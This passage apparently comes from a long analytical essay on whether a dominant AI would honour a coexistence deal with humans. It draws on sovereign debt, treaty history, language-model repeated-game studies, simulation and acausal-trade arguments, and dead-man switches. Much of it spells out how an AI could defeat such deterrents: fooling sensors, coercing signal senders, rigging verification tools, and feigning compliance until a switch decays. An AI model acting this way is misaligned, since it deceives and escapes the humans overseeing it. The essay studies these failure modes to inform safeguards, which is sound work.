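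Humans would lack that. If no individual's cooperation is worth anything to the AI, perfect unity among all eight billion people wouldn't help. A boycott would need members whose trade the AI valued, and those could only be other AIs. They would also have to be willing to stop dealing with it because it had broken its word to humans. The Italians and Spaniards in Bruges apparently didn't do this for the Germans in the years after 1282. An AI could likewise break its word to humans while keeping it with everyone who was able to hurt it.

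### The debtor who can save

Foreign lenders can seldom seize much from a government that stops repaying them. One explanation is that governments repay anyway because they want to be able to borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, showed that this can't be the whole reason for a small country, because after defaulting it can save for itself instead of borrowing.

In a simplified version of their argument, lenders let a country owe up to 100 at 5% interest. In good years it pays off some of the debt, and in bad years it borrows back up to the limit. One year, when it owes the full 100, it defaults and opens a savings account abroad that also pays 5%. From then on, it deposits 10 whenever it would have paid off 10 of debt, and withdraws 10 whenever it would have borrowed 10. The account protects the country against bad years as well as the loan did, and the country no longer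 pays 5 a year in interest. The lenders can work this out, so they don't lend in the first place.

Bulow and Rogoff then add direct penalties, such as disrupting the country's trade. Lenders can now lend, but only up to the value of those penalties. A good record of repaying foreign loans doesn't raise the limit. The proof assumes that the country can still hold assets abroad after it defaults, and that it isn't tied to any one lender.

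An AI that lacks spare parts, backup power and the ability to repair itself might keep the deal so that people will help it in an emergency. But it can build up these reserves itself, using resources it had promised to humans. Once it has them, the threat of never helping it again no longer deters it from breaking the deal.

Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, object that standard models treat each relationship separately. In their model, a government that cheats in one relationship looks untrustworthy in others too, and this can support large debts. Bulow and Rogoff had allowed for something similar, such as a default that sets off a trade war, but pointed out that the country could then borrow only as much as the trade war would cost it. So reputation can restrain a self-sufficient debtor if the distrust spreads to a relationship it still values.

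An AI with no equal knows of no one whose trust it needs, though it may suspect that such parties exist. If there are other AIs of similar strength, a breach would show them that the AI breaks promises to parties who can't retaliate. An AI that can retaliate would learn little from this about how it would be treated itself, but one that expects to fall behind would learn a great deal and have good reason to avoid deals that leave it exposed later. The penalty for cheating humans therefore depends on how much the AI expects to need the trust of partners who may one day be weak.

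### Treaties with Native American nations

The United States made treaties with Native American nations as it went from fearing them to overpowering them. In the early years, both sides stood to gain from peace. The Independent Institute notes that the fur trade was profitable for the English and war was costly. According to Plains Humanities, the colonial powers signed treaties because they weren't strong enough to win by force, but after 1812, as the population balance shifted, treaties became a way to acquire land.

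To measure the change, Spirling collected around 600 treaties from 1784 to 1911, converted them into machine-readable text and compared their language statistically (*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, 2014). He then used some well-known examples to help place each treaty on a scale from less to more harsh. The original article, *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), defines harshness by the land and resources that a treaty required a tribe to give up.

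Spirling found that the terms of US agreements with tribes became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. The terms changed little in 1871, when the president lost the power to negotiate treaties with tribes, although historians had pointed to that year as a possible turning point. He concludes that when one side has overwhelming economic and military power, the institutions that handle its negotiations make little difference to the other side.

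Other research supports this. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney found, as reported in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. They link the reversal to the standing army set up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias.

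Spirling's scale measures what new treaties demanded, not whether the government kept the old ones. But a party that can impose a new treaty doesn't need to break the old one openly. Plains Humanities counts the Lakotas' surrender of the Black Hills in 1877 among the agreements the United States obtained by fraud or duress. An AI could rewrite a coexistence deal the same way, by proposing a series of amendments that humans couldn't refuse. Anyone who judged the AI by its formal compliance would then see a clean record.

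Some US promises to Native American nations survived the shift in power. When Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, it agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*, and the survey chapter *Treaties and Treaty Making* notes that treaties kept the force of law. The Independent Institute puts total payments for Native American land at about $800 million by the twentieth century. These cases show that a much stronger party doesn't always take everything it can. They are weaker evidence that reputation restrains it, since the legal commitments rested on the stronger side's own legislature and law. A single AI might not have a similar internal body to hold it to a treaty.

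In the early years, fear of war made the United States government try to keep its word to the tribes, though without much success. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how George Washington had General Josiah Harmar evict settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to tribes. More settlers kept coming. By 1786 the tribes had formed an alliance, the United Indian Nations, which gave them some of the collective power of a guild. The alliance could no longer give them leverage once the United States was able to defeat all its members together.

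### Language models in repeated games

Researchers have watched current language models make and break promises over many rounds, though they can't yet observe an AI with no equal. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five copies of the same model play ten rounds of a game, with 20 repetitions for each of six games and three models. In every round, each copy wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its actual move. It then saw what everyone had done and rated the others' trustworthiness, and the ratings went into its next prompt. Making an announcement carried no penalty and wasn't binding, and each copy was told to maximise its own outcome.

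The table gives the percentage of announcements that the models broke, averaged over all ten rounds, with the first and last rounds in brackets.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: five people split a restaurant bill | 97 (90 → 92) | 27 (100 → 21) | 98 (96 → 98) |
| El Farol Bar: going out pays only if few others go | 49 (46 → 43) | 37 (39 → 27) | 99 (100 → 99) |
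| Tragedy of the Commons: overfishing empties a lake | 74 (86 → 71) | 54 (95 → 41) | 10 (31 → 7) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: everyone loses unless someone volunteers | 29 (10 → 33) | 62 (60 → 58) | 66 (98 → 70) |
| Public Goods: contributions grow and everyone shares them | 26 (97 → 5) | 20 (100 → 8) | 88 (89 → 90) |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15 (57 → 11) | 0 (0 → 0) | 25 (72 → 10) |

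When games were repeated, Claude became much more honest in three of them, and GPT-5.2 did in Public Goods and Weakest Link. Llama became more honest in Weakest Link and, from a lower starting point, in the Tragedy of the Commons. GPT-5.2 became less honest with repetition in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

More honesty didn't always mean more cooperation. In the Diner's Dilemma, each player earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but any one player does better by ordering the expensive dish. Claude's payoff was 2.00 in both the first round, when it broke every announcement, and the last, when it broke a fifth of them. It had mostly stopped lying about its order, but it kept ordering the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 did much the same in Public Goods, where its payoff ended at 5.03, close to the 5 that each player earns when nobody contributes. Claude did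 become more cooperative in that game, where its payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, out of 7.50 for full cooperation.

Some broken announcements were harmless. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama broke nearly all of its announcements by promising to order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. But when Shi and colleagues put one Llama among four copies of Claude, it earned 0.02 a round while they earned 2.62. Llama acted as though their announcements were commitments, and the gap remained after ten rounds. Repetition protects a player only if the player stops cooperating after being cheated.

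In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of getting selfish players to cooperate. They tested six models, counting one model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two, in four games similar to the Diner's Dilemma. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 1 when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single round, no mechanism | 0.07 |
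| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 |
| New partners each round, with a record of each partner's past moves | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of the partner's earlier partners as well | 0.23 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts that transfer points between players | 0.80 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, though the guarantee is slightly weaker for simple records. Contracts and mediators did best in practice, but the software running the game carried out whatever the players had agreed, and a coexistence deal has no such enforcement. Repeated play needs no enforcer, and its average rose to 0.99 when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, which suggests that they would stop cooperating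 once it no longer benefited them.

Playing with new partners was the least effective mechanism, and it is the one closest to other AIs judging an AI by how it treated humans. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They seem to respond better to how a partner has treated them. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), models played a survival game in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin and trusting a wrong answer could be fatal. Four of six models checked a consistently reliable teammate 60% to 85% less often than one whose history they didn't know. They resumed checking after it failed, and they took longer to trust it again than they had to trust it at first. Chen tested reliability within a team, though, so the results don't show whether an AI would shun a partner for breaking a promise to someone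 else.

None of these games tests the conditions under which a coexistence deal is most likely to fail. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 for cheating a cooperative partner, 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. With the chance of another round as the discount factor, Thompson's formula gives a threshold of (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 0.5. The experiments used chances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, all well above the threshold, and repeated play worked about equally well at each. An AI that no longer needed humans would be below the threshold. The games also differ from that situation because every player could lower the others' payoffs in the next round, and none could grow stronger or become independent of the rest.

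A closer test would let one player promise the others a share of its points. From a round known in advance, nothing the others did would affect that player's score. If it stopped sharing at that round, the result would match the theory. If it kept sharing, its reputation with the other players couldn't be the reason.

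## Check whether unseen observers would hold the AI

An AI with no equal on Earth may still suspect that unseen observers will judge how it treats humans. Its world might be a test that someone else is running. It might one day meet an alien civilisation that wants to know what became of the humans. Or there might be other courses of history in which humans kept control and would give up resources to protect humans who lost it. These observers' power over the AI wouldn't depend on how strong humans are here. If the AI expected them to treat it worse for breaking the deal, that penalty would remain after rivals stopped being a threat, and the AI couldn't reduce it by growing or improving its defences.

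### Tests the AI can't recognise

Turchin (2021) recounts in *Message to Any Future AI* that Rolf Nelson proposed an early version of the idea in 2007. Nelson promised that if humanity ever built a friendly superintelligence, he would have it copy the hostile AIs that people might have built instead. The superintelligence would run each copy in a simulation and switch off any copy that destroyed the simulated humanity. A hostile AI in the real world that had read the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't one of the copies.

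Suppose one AI takes over the real Earth, and a civilisation elsewhere runs 999 simulated takeovers, each so accurate that the AI inside sees exactly what the real one sees. An AI that knows only this can't tell from what it sees whether it is the real one, so it should put the chance at 1 in 1,000.

Observers might also influence the AI without simulating it, through acausal trade. This is cooperation between parties who can't communicate or affect each other, but can predict each other. The usual introduction is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind. You then take either both boxes or only the second.

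*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes the two main views. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that gives you the best spread of outcomes. Causal decision theory does too, but holds fixed whatever you can't control. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so a causal reasoner takes both. An evidential reasoner leaves the $1,000, because people who do that usually find the million. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) notes that a predictor with 50.05% accuracy is enough.

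The predictor could instead be humans from another history. They work out what a given AI would do, and devote some of their resources to its goals only if it would spare the humans in its own world. An AI that reasons evidentially has a motive to spare the humans in its world, even though the two worlds never communicate. A causal reasoner has no such motive unless it thinks it may be in a simulation, where sparing humans would cause those outside to devote resources to its goals.

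### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turned these ideas into a concrete proposal:

1. Somewhere, a human civilisation gives its most powerful AI the right goals, survives and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It spends a little of its wealth on simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations must fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over, but hasn't yet built far more intelligent successors.
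3. In some of them, a misaligned AI takes over. To pass the test, it must stop anyone from building other dangerous AIs, leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and alter its own code so that it will never harm them.
4. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, the most it can expect is a server to run on.
5. A misaligned AI that takes over in the real world can't tell which situation it is in. Sparing humans costs it one planet if its world is real and earns it ten if its world is a test. Either way, it may go on to conquer everything else.

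The AI has to change its code before it can find out whether its world is a simulation. Otherwise it could leave humans alone for a while, build successors clever enough to find out, and kill everyone once it knew nobody was testing it.

### Large shares and small ones

Soares had argued in his post two years earlier against the hope that an AI with a sophisticated decision theory would leave humanity a few stars out of a cooperative spirit. Such an AI cooperates only when that gets it more of what it wants. Soares imagines humans asking for half the reachable universe and promising to spend part of it on simulations that reward the AI. The AI has the whole universe if it refuses, but only 51% if it agrees and gets 1% back, so it refuses however many simulations the humans promise to run.

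He adds that simulators might reward any behaviour, such as filling the universe with corkscrews. He also argues that an AI could recognise the real world because it contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could run. Finally, he expects a sensible AI to ignore threats, since giving in to one invites more.

Most of these objections are weak when humans ask for only one planet. The reward Matolcsi proposes comes from worlds that humans already hold, and descendants with whole galaxies could run much better simulations than we can, and even interfere with the AI's senses and reasoning. The offer is also not a threat in Soares's sense, because an AI that fails the test is meant to end up no worse off than if nobody had run the simulation. Nelson's promise, which ends with the AI switched off, is harder to defend on this point. In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Soares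 withdrew his first calculation after Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out how little the humans were asking for.

Soares argued against small shares as well as large ones. In a section of his post on the small ones, he says that someone still has to give up the resources for them, and that whatever goodwill exists among simulators is spread over a huge number of possible causes. Answering that objection requires numerical estimates.

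### The input that decides the result

Suppose the AI must give up a billionth of the resources it could reach to spare humans. It thinks there is a 1% chance that its world is a test, and that the reward for passing is a millionth of the resources of a real universe. On average, the AI then gains 1% of a millionth, or ten billionths, by sparing humans and loses slightly less than one billionth, so it should spare them.

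The chance of a test seems to matter most here, and humans could apparently raise it by promising more simulations. But more simulations have to share the same budget. Let *p* be the proportion of histories in which humans win, and suppose an AI of this kind wins in all the others. The winning humans spend a fraction *f* of their resources on rewards, divided equally among *n* simulations, and *c* is the fraction that sparing humans costs a real AI. An AI that counts simulated and real takeovers equally puts the chance of a test at *np*/(*np* + 1 − *p*), and the reward in each test is *f*/*n*. Comparing the expected gain with the expected cost, *n* cancels out, and the AI spares humans if

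*pf* ≥ (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is the compliance test again, with a lost reward as the penalty. It assumes that every history contains the same resources and that the AI values them equally wherever they are. The table shows how much the winners would have to give up.

| Histories in which humans win | Cost to the AI of sparing humans | Smallest share the winners must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 billionth | 1 billionth |
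| 10% | 1 billionth | 9 billionths |
| 10% | 10 billionths | 90 billionths |
| 10% | 1 millionth | 9 millionths |
| 1 in a million | 1 billionth | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billionth | nearly everything |
| 1 in 4 × 10²² | 1 billionth | more than they have |

Sparing humans would harm the AI's interests mostly by delaying its expansion. Redwood Research guesses that keeping people alive would slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and lose it well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Matolcsi allows for a year's delay, which might lose it ten billionths if aliens are expanding towards us, and thinks humans could easily offer a hundred billionths in compensation. If humans win in 10% of histories, the expected compensation is ten billionths, just enough to cover the loss. An impatient AI might count a month's delay as a loss of more than a millionth, in which case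 this offer would be far too small.

The same inequality limits what humans can ask for. If they win in 10% of histories and give the AI 100 billionths of their resources in those histories, they can get at most about 11 billionths of the AI's resources in return. Even if they gave the AI everything, they could get only a ninth of its resources.

Reasonable guesses about how much the AI would give up by keeping the deal differ by a factor of about a thousand, but guesses about how often humans win differ by a factor of more than 10²⁰, so the second input determines the result.

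### How often humans win

The argument over this number draws on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events among particles split history into branches that all exist. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares warns that giving humanity a 20% chance of survival doesn't mean believing that it survives in 20% of branches. The doubt may be about something all the branches share, such as how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. If that is very hard, nearly all of them fail. If survival would have taken 75 lucky coin flips in a row, only about 1 in 4 × 10²² branches survive, and their combined wealth couldn't buy the other branches a single star.

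Matolcsi thinks the world is too chaotic for odds like that. He also sees no reason the rescuers must have split off from us recently, since a society that diverged 200 years ago might have had the same idea. Soares agrees that the odds improve greatly over decades, because small disturbances change who is born. But rescuers who split off earlier have many more lost populations to choose from, and less reason to choose ours.

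Greenblatt extends the group to any evolved species. If evolved life controls 1% of everything and devotes a millionth of that to saving others, the total is ten billionths of everything, about ten times what sparing humans would take. He describes this as insurance, which civilisations would want before they knew whether they would survive. Soares answers that nobody shares cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who has a visible tumour. Greenblatt replies that people would have joined the pool before anyone started smoking.

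This kind of insurance makes the favourable rows of the table more plausible than rescue by our near relatives does, but it relies on aliens caring about strangers. The winners might also decide not to pay. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself now because he expects to feel less strongly about it after a million safe years, but critics told him that nothing he does today can bind his future self. He promised only to argue for the scheme if no serious new objection turns up. An AI that puts the chance of payment at one half would halve *f*, which matters little compared with the uncertainty about *p*.

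### Civilisations the AI may meet

Aliens in the AI's own universe could reward or punish it directly, but they are probably far away. Matolcsi puts the nearest expanding civilisation at 100 million light years or more, because if such civilisations were more common, one would have reached Earth already. The AI would therefore have a very long time to edit the record of what it did here before it met them.

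Even aliens who learned that the AI had broken its deal might not mind. Foreign merchants in Bruges kept trading with the city although it mistreated the Germans, and Soares likewise doubts that many aliens would refuse to deal with an AI because it had exploited a party too weak to resist. But he was considering an AI with half a universe to gain. If the AI would gain only a billionth of one by breaking its word, losing even a very small amount of alien trade would be enough to deter it.

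He thinks it more likely that aliens would buy us. The AI could scan people's brains before killing them and keep the scans in case a sympathetic civilisation offered something for them. Redwood Research estimates that preserving humans only as digital copies might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI that preserved humans only to sell them could therefore still kill everyone on Earth, which would break a coexistence deal.

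Redwood estimates about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from its own preferences or from trade. A reader who replied gave 5–10% to trade with aliens and about 1% to trade with other branches. These are guesses, and no experiment is likely to narrow them soon.

An AI might also never reason this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that even if acausal reasoning maximises expected utility by its own standard, the agents that use it needn't be the ones that gain resources. Matolcsi accepts that a shrewd AI might dismiss hypothetical simulators and take Earth. AIs trained to seek reward may be easier to influence, and Redwood Research lists simulation as one way distant parties could influence them. But those parties could include misaligned AIs that took over elsewhere and want their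 younger copies to ignore humans. Matolcsi replies that these AIs would have to outbid people who value Earth far more than any other planet.

### Whether signing a deal would matter

Matolcsi's simulators reward the AI for what it does, whether or not it promised to do it. An AI that never negotiated with anyone gets its ten planets for leaving humans alone, and so does an AI that promised humans a tenth of the solar system but left them only Earth. Matolcsi would add up to ten more planets for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants don't mind, but his scheme doesn't enforce a larger share for humans just because it was in a contract.

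A written deal could still help the AI work out what the observers want. Soares objects that humans can't specify what they value precisely enough for an AI to deliver it. Matolcsi replies that "leave people alone on Earth" is much easier to interpret than a full account of human values, and that an AI is good at predicting what humans will reward. A deal that spelled out those terms would make the prediction even easier. The deal's timing also matters, because an AI that has to restrict itself when it signs does so while it is young and unsure whether its world is real, which is when the argument is strongest.

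The argument also supports a general policy of sparing the weak. Turchin gives the simplest reason for this, which is that an AI can later reverse a decision to spare humans but not a decision to kill them. However, such a policy would cover many others besides humans. One critic of Matolcsi suggested that people who believe the argument should immediately stop being cruel to crows, in case the descendants of crows rule some other history and are testing us. Matolcsi thinks the cases differ because some of the humans who survive AI will remember being afraid of it, whereas no crow ever feared losing a war to primates and wished for a scheme like his. If he is right, an AI has more reason to spare the species that built it than we have to spare crows, even if it never agreed to a deal.

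## Check whether a dead-man switch would still deter

Unlike a reputation, a dead-man switch can restrain an AI even if nobody else would react to a breach. Trains have a harmless version that applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle. In a coexistence deal, humans would build the switch while they were still strong, aim it at something the AI values, and keep sending it an all-clear signal for as long as the AI kept the terms. If the AI killed them, the signal would stop and the switch would damage what the AI values.

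### Why nobody should have to decide

Suppose humans kept a button instead. If the AI breaks the deal, the survivors can press it to destroy some of the AI's factories, but only by wrecking the power stations they need to survive. Pressing it wouldn't recover anything they had lost. The AI can work this out, and it could also offer them a little land in return for not pressing the button.

Nuclear strategists faced the same difficulty. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling asks how a country can persuade an enemy that it would start a war that would ruin them both. In one of his examples, from a Joseph Conrad novel, the London police leave a bomb-maker alone because he carries explosives and a trigger, and they believe he would blow himself up. Schelling doubts that a responsible government could convince anyone that it would do the same. Instead, it has to give up the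 choice to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. He writes that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone saw a way out that the threatening side had forgotten to close.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that might start a total war on any day. The box's owner shows the enemy that the wheel will keep spinning until they comply, and that he can't stop it. The more automatic the box is, the less the enemy gains by waiting to see whether the owner loses his nerve.

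### What the Soviet Union built

The best-known real attempt at a dead-man switch is the Soviet Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand in the West. On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles taking off 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993) reported in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the first was a communications rocket, which broadcast a launch order to the second. In a war, such rockets would fly over the missile fields and order the surviving missiles to launch, even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

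Accounts differ on whether a person still had to decide to launch. Blair, who interviewed designers and operators of the system, described a small crew carrying out mechanical steps while electronics did the rest. But Viktor Surikov, who said he had helped design an automatic trigger with light, radiation and seismic sensors, told an interviewer in 1993 that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it and that it "was never realized" (interviewer's notes in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, also concludes from Soviet documents that the system never operated automatically.

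The documents and Surikov's testimony make it more likely that a launch required a human decision. This may differ little from Blair's account, though, because Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom the crew at the reserve command post had. If the crew had strict orders to launch once certain conditions held, the system would have been close to what Blair described.

Perimeter is weak evidence on whether a dead-man switch deters, because the Soviet Union didn't tell the United States about it. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), says one reason was fear that the Americans would disable it. He finds another reason more interesting, which is that the Soviets also built it to deter themselves. An account by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) suggests how that could work. After an alarm, leaders could authorise retaliation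 in advance and then wait for nuclear explosions, so they had less reason to launch in a hurry. Podvig found that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode in a crisis and warning the other side, but the idea had too little support among the leadership.

### Designing a switch for an AI

The switch has to threaten something the AI already owns. If it destroyed only the land and power stations left to humans, the AI would lose nothing of its own when the switch worked and would gain the whole human share when it failed, so breaking the deal would still be worth trying. A device that made Earth uninhabitable wouldn't deter an AI whose factories were on other planets. Better targets would be data centres, chip plants and power supplies that the AI couldn't quickly replace. Mohseni's model implies that the same damage matters less to an AI as it grows, so the human claim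 would have to be a fixed amount.

Choosing the trigger is harder. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference work on Russia's arsenal, lists three conditions for a Soviet launch without a direct order from the supreme commander. He must have authorised it beforehand, the command system must have lost contact with him, and sensors must have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory. An AI could break a coexistence deal without doing anything as conspicuous as setting off a nuclear explosion. It could slowly shrink the human share, or imprison the people who send the signal and make them keep sending it.

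More sensors help only up to a point. Suppose a switch has three independent sensors, each with a 90% chance of detecting a real breach and a 10% chance of a false alarm in any year. If one alarm is enough to fire the switch, it responds to 99.9% of breaches but goes off by mistake in 27% of years. If all three have to agree, it goes off by mistake in only 0.1% of years but responds to only 73% of breaches. Requiring all three to agree also lets the AI keep the switch from firing by fooling any one sensor.

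Someone should be able to stop the switch after a false alarm, but the AI could then threaten, bribe or deceive that person. Perimeter's designers considered having the rockets launch automatically unless a stop order arrived in time. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the planners rejected this because they might not have been able to stop the process once it had begun. Requiring several people in different places to agree to a stop order would make them harder to coerce, but stopping a mistake would take longer.

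The switch also has to survive the AI's first attack. According to Podvig, one Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an American attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets. Humans could likewise build several devices, each able to do all the damage. If they built ten, each with a 15% chance of surviving, and the devices failed independently, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one survived. But if all ten shared a flaw, an AI that found it could disable them together. Each additional device would also add to the risk of an accident.

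Finally, humans have to convince the AI that the switch works. Schelling points out that proving a weapon works may require showing the enemy things that help it prepare a defence. An observer may also learn little from a launch alone. In 1984, the Americans saw both missiles but at first missed the test's significance. With an AI, humans could build many devices, let the AI pick one at random, and set it off against a dummy target. The AI would learn how reliable the devices were without learning where the others were, though each test would also teach it something about the design.

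Whether a dead-man switch deters the AI depends on the AI's own estimate of whether it can disarm the switch. If it wrongly believes it can, it will break the deal anyway, and the switch will go off without having prevented the breach.

### The chance that the switch still fires

In the running example, the fixed claim is 1 unit a year and the possible permanent loss is 5 units a year, so the deal passes the compliance test only if the chance of punishment is at least 20%. If the AI thinks the switch has a 50% chance of firing after a breach, the expected penalty is 2.5 units a year, and the deal passes.

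Schelling recommends keeping the chance of punishment just above the minimum needed to deter, because a larger threat carries more risk without deterring any better. This works only if that chance stays the same. An AI that is still learning could find ways to lower it, so humans would need a wide margin.

Suppose the AI studies the switch and lowers the chance of its firing by a tenth each year.

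| Years since the deal | Chance that the switch fires | Expected penalty, in units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 19% | 0.97 |
| 20 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 32 | 1.7% | 0.09 |

By year nine, the penalty is smaller than the claim. If the AI made progress at only 2% a year, the penalty would take 46 years to fall that far. The rate of progress is invented, and nobody knows what it would be for a real switch, but any steady decline eventually brings the chance below the threshold.

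### When the switch fires by accident

Schelling notes that a watchdog that bites trespassers may also bite people who don't trespass. If a dead-man switch has a 0.5% chance of going off by mistake each year, the chance of at least one accident within a century is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. A coexistence deal has no end date, and over a thousand years an accident would be almost certain.

Accidents also weaken deterrence, because an AI that keeps the deal remains exposed to them. In the running example, the AI values each year's output at 99% of the previous year's, so permanently losing 5 units a year is equivalent to losing 500 units today. A 0.5% chance each year of losing that much is an average loss of 2.5 units a year, which is more than the human claim. If the AI breaks the deal and the switch doesn't fire, it can dismantle the switch and end the risk.

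The next table accounts for this. It assumes that the chance of the switch firing after a breach stays constant, and that the AI stops honouring the human claim once the switch has fired.

| Chance of an accident each year | Chance of an accident within a century | Chance of firing after a breach needed to deter the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 47% |
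| 1% | 63% | 60% |

A dead-man switch with a 50% chance of firing after a breach barely deters the AI if the risk of accidental firing is 0.5% a year. At 1% a year, the switch no longer deters the AI, which would rather breach the deal immediately than keep facing the risk of an accident.

Podvig reports that the Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch, a related risk, to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Waiting for actual explosions also protected them against false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported several American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, recognised the error. Many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but the Russian Nuclear Forces Project argues that nobody would have launched on that alarm alone. A dead-man switch could likewise wait for strong physical evidence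 of a breach, but then it would have to survive whatever produced the evidence.

If the switch went off by accident, people would bear much of the harm. Those living near the targets might die, and others could lose electricity or food if they relied on the same infrastructure as the AI. Many of them would never have agreed to the switch, including everyone born after the deal. They would also lose the threat that had protected them, and be left with an AI that had just lost part of its industry through no fault of its own. A mistake could be corrected afterwards if the switch withheld an asset instead of destroying it.

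### An AI that helps with the design, or waits

Some writers on negotiated settlements see a dead-man switch as a possible way for an AI to reassure humans. An AI that wants a deal has a reason to accept the switch, because without some assurance humans might fight while they still can. The AI could also help design the switch, and would probably find faults that human engineers had missed.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that an AI clever enough to build a robust safeguard is also clever enough to make it easy to bypass later. The AI could offer tools for checking the design, but humans couldn't tell whether the tools were rigged. This is a strong reason not to let the AI design the switch or write the tests. It applies less to a simple device that people built themselves and understand completely, which has fewer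 places to hide a weakness. But the AI could still get around a simple device without tampering with it, for instance by building spare capacity that the device couldn't reach.

The supplement also says that humans would have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. But that is the point in dispute if humans built the switch before the AI became superintelligent. If the switch still worked, the AI would face punishment no matter how much smarter it had become than the people who built it.

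An AI that found no weakness at first could wait. In the example where the chance of firing falls by a tenth each year, the deal fails the compliance test in year nine, but a patient AI wouldn't break it that year. By waiting another year, it gives up 1 unit but makes the eventual breach safer. Leaving accidents aside, an AI that values each year's output at 99% of the year before does best by waiting until year 32, when the chance of firing has dropped below 2%. Humans would see 23 more years of perfect compliance after the switch stopped giving the AI enough reason to comply. With a 0.5% chance of an accident each year, the AI would break the deal in year 20 instead.

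Regular maintenance could slow the decline. The Russians have kept working on Perimeter. Blair wrote in 1993 that they spent lavishly on modernising it, and Interfax later announced another modernisation in a headline translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* But humans who had closed their laboratories and lost their engineers might need the AI's help to maintain a switch aimed at it. Mohseni argues that a commitment device built later reflects the AI's greater bargaining power by then. Repairs negotiated later would have the same problem, so the original deal should give humans the right to inspect, replace and improve the switch without asking the AI again.

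Random tests would reveal ordinary wear. Suppose humans test 20 devices and count the switch as sound if at least eight work. If each device has a 50% chance of working, the switch would pass about 87% of the time. If each has a 20% chance, it would pass only about 3% of the time. But such tests use up devices, and they measure how the switch responds to a breach staged by humans. An AI that had found a weakness could let every test succeed and exploit the weakness only when it broke the deal.

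Humans would need other signs of that kind of decay. They could track how much of the AI's output still depended on the targets, and whether it was building duplicates out of range. They could also track how much output the AI would give up to make accidents less likely. An AI that still feared the switch would value a lower accident rate, so a sudden loss of interest would be a warning. But an AI that no longer feared the switch could hide this by continuing to give up 1 or 2 units a year, a negligible loss if it produced 10,000.

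## Check whether escrowed capabilities would still bind

Under an escrow arrangement, custodians hold something the AI values, such as computing capacity, energy, access keys or copies of itself, and pass it to the AI in instalments for as long as the AI keeps the terms. The asset may be something the AI gave up or something it never had. If the custodians withhold it by mistake, they can hand it over the next day, whereas a dead-man switch that goes off by mistake does lasting damage.

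Humans would have to set this up while they were still strong enough to insist on it. After that, the custodians could be quite weak, as long as the AI could neither take the asset from them nor make another.

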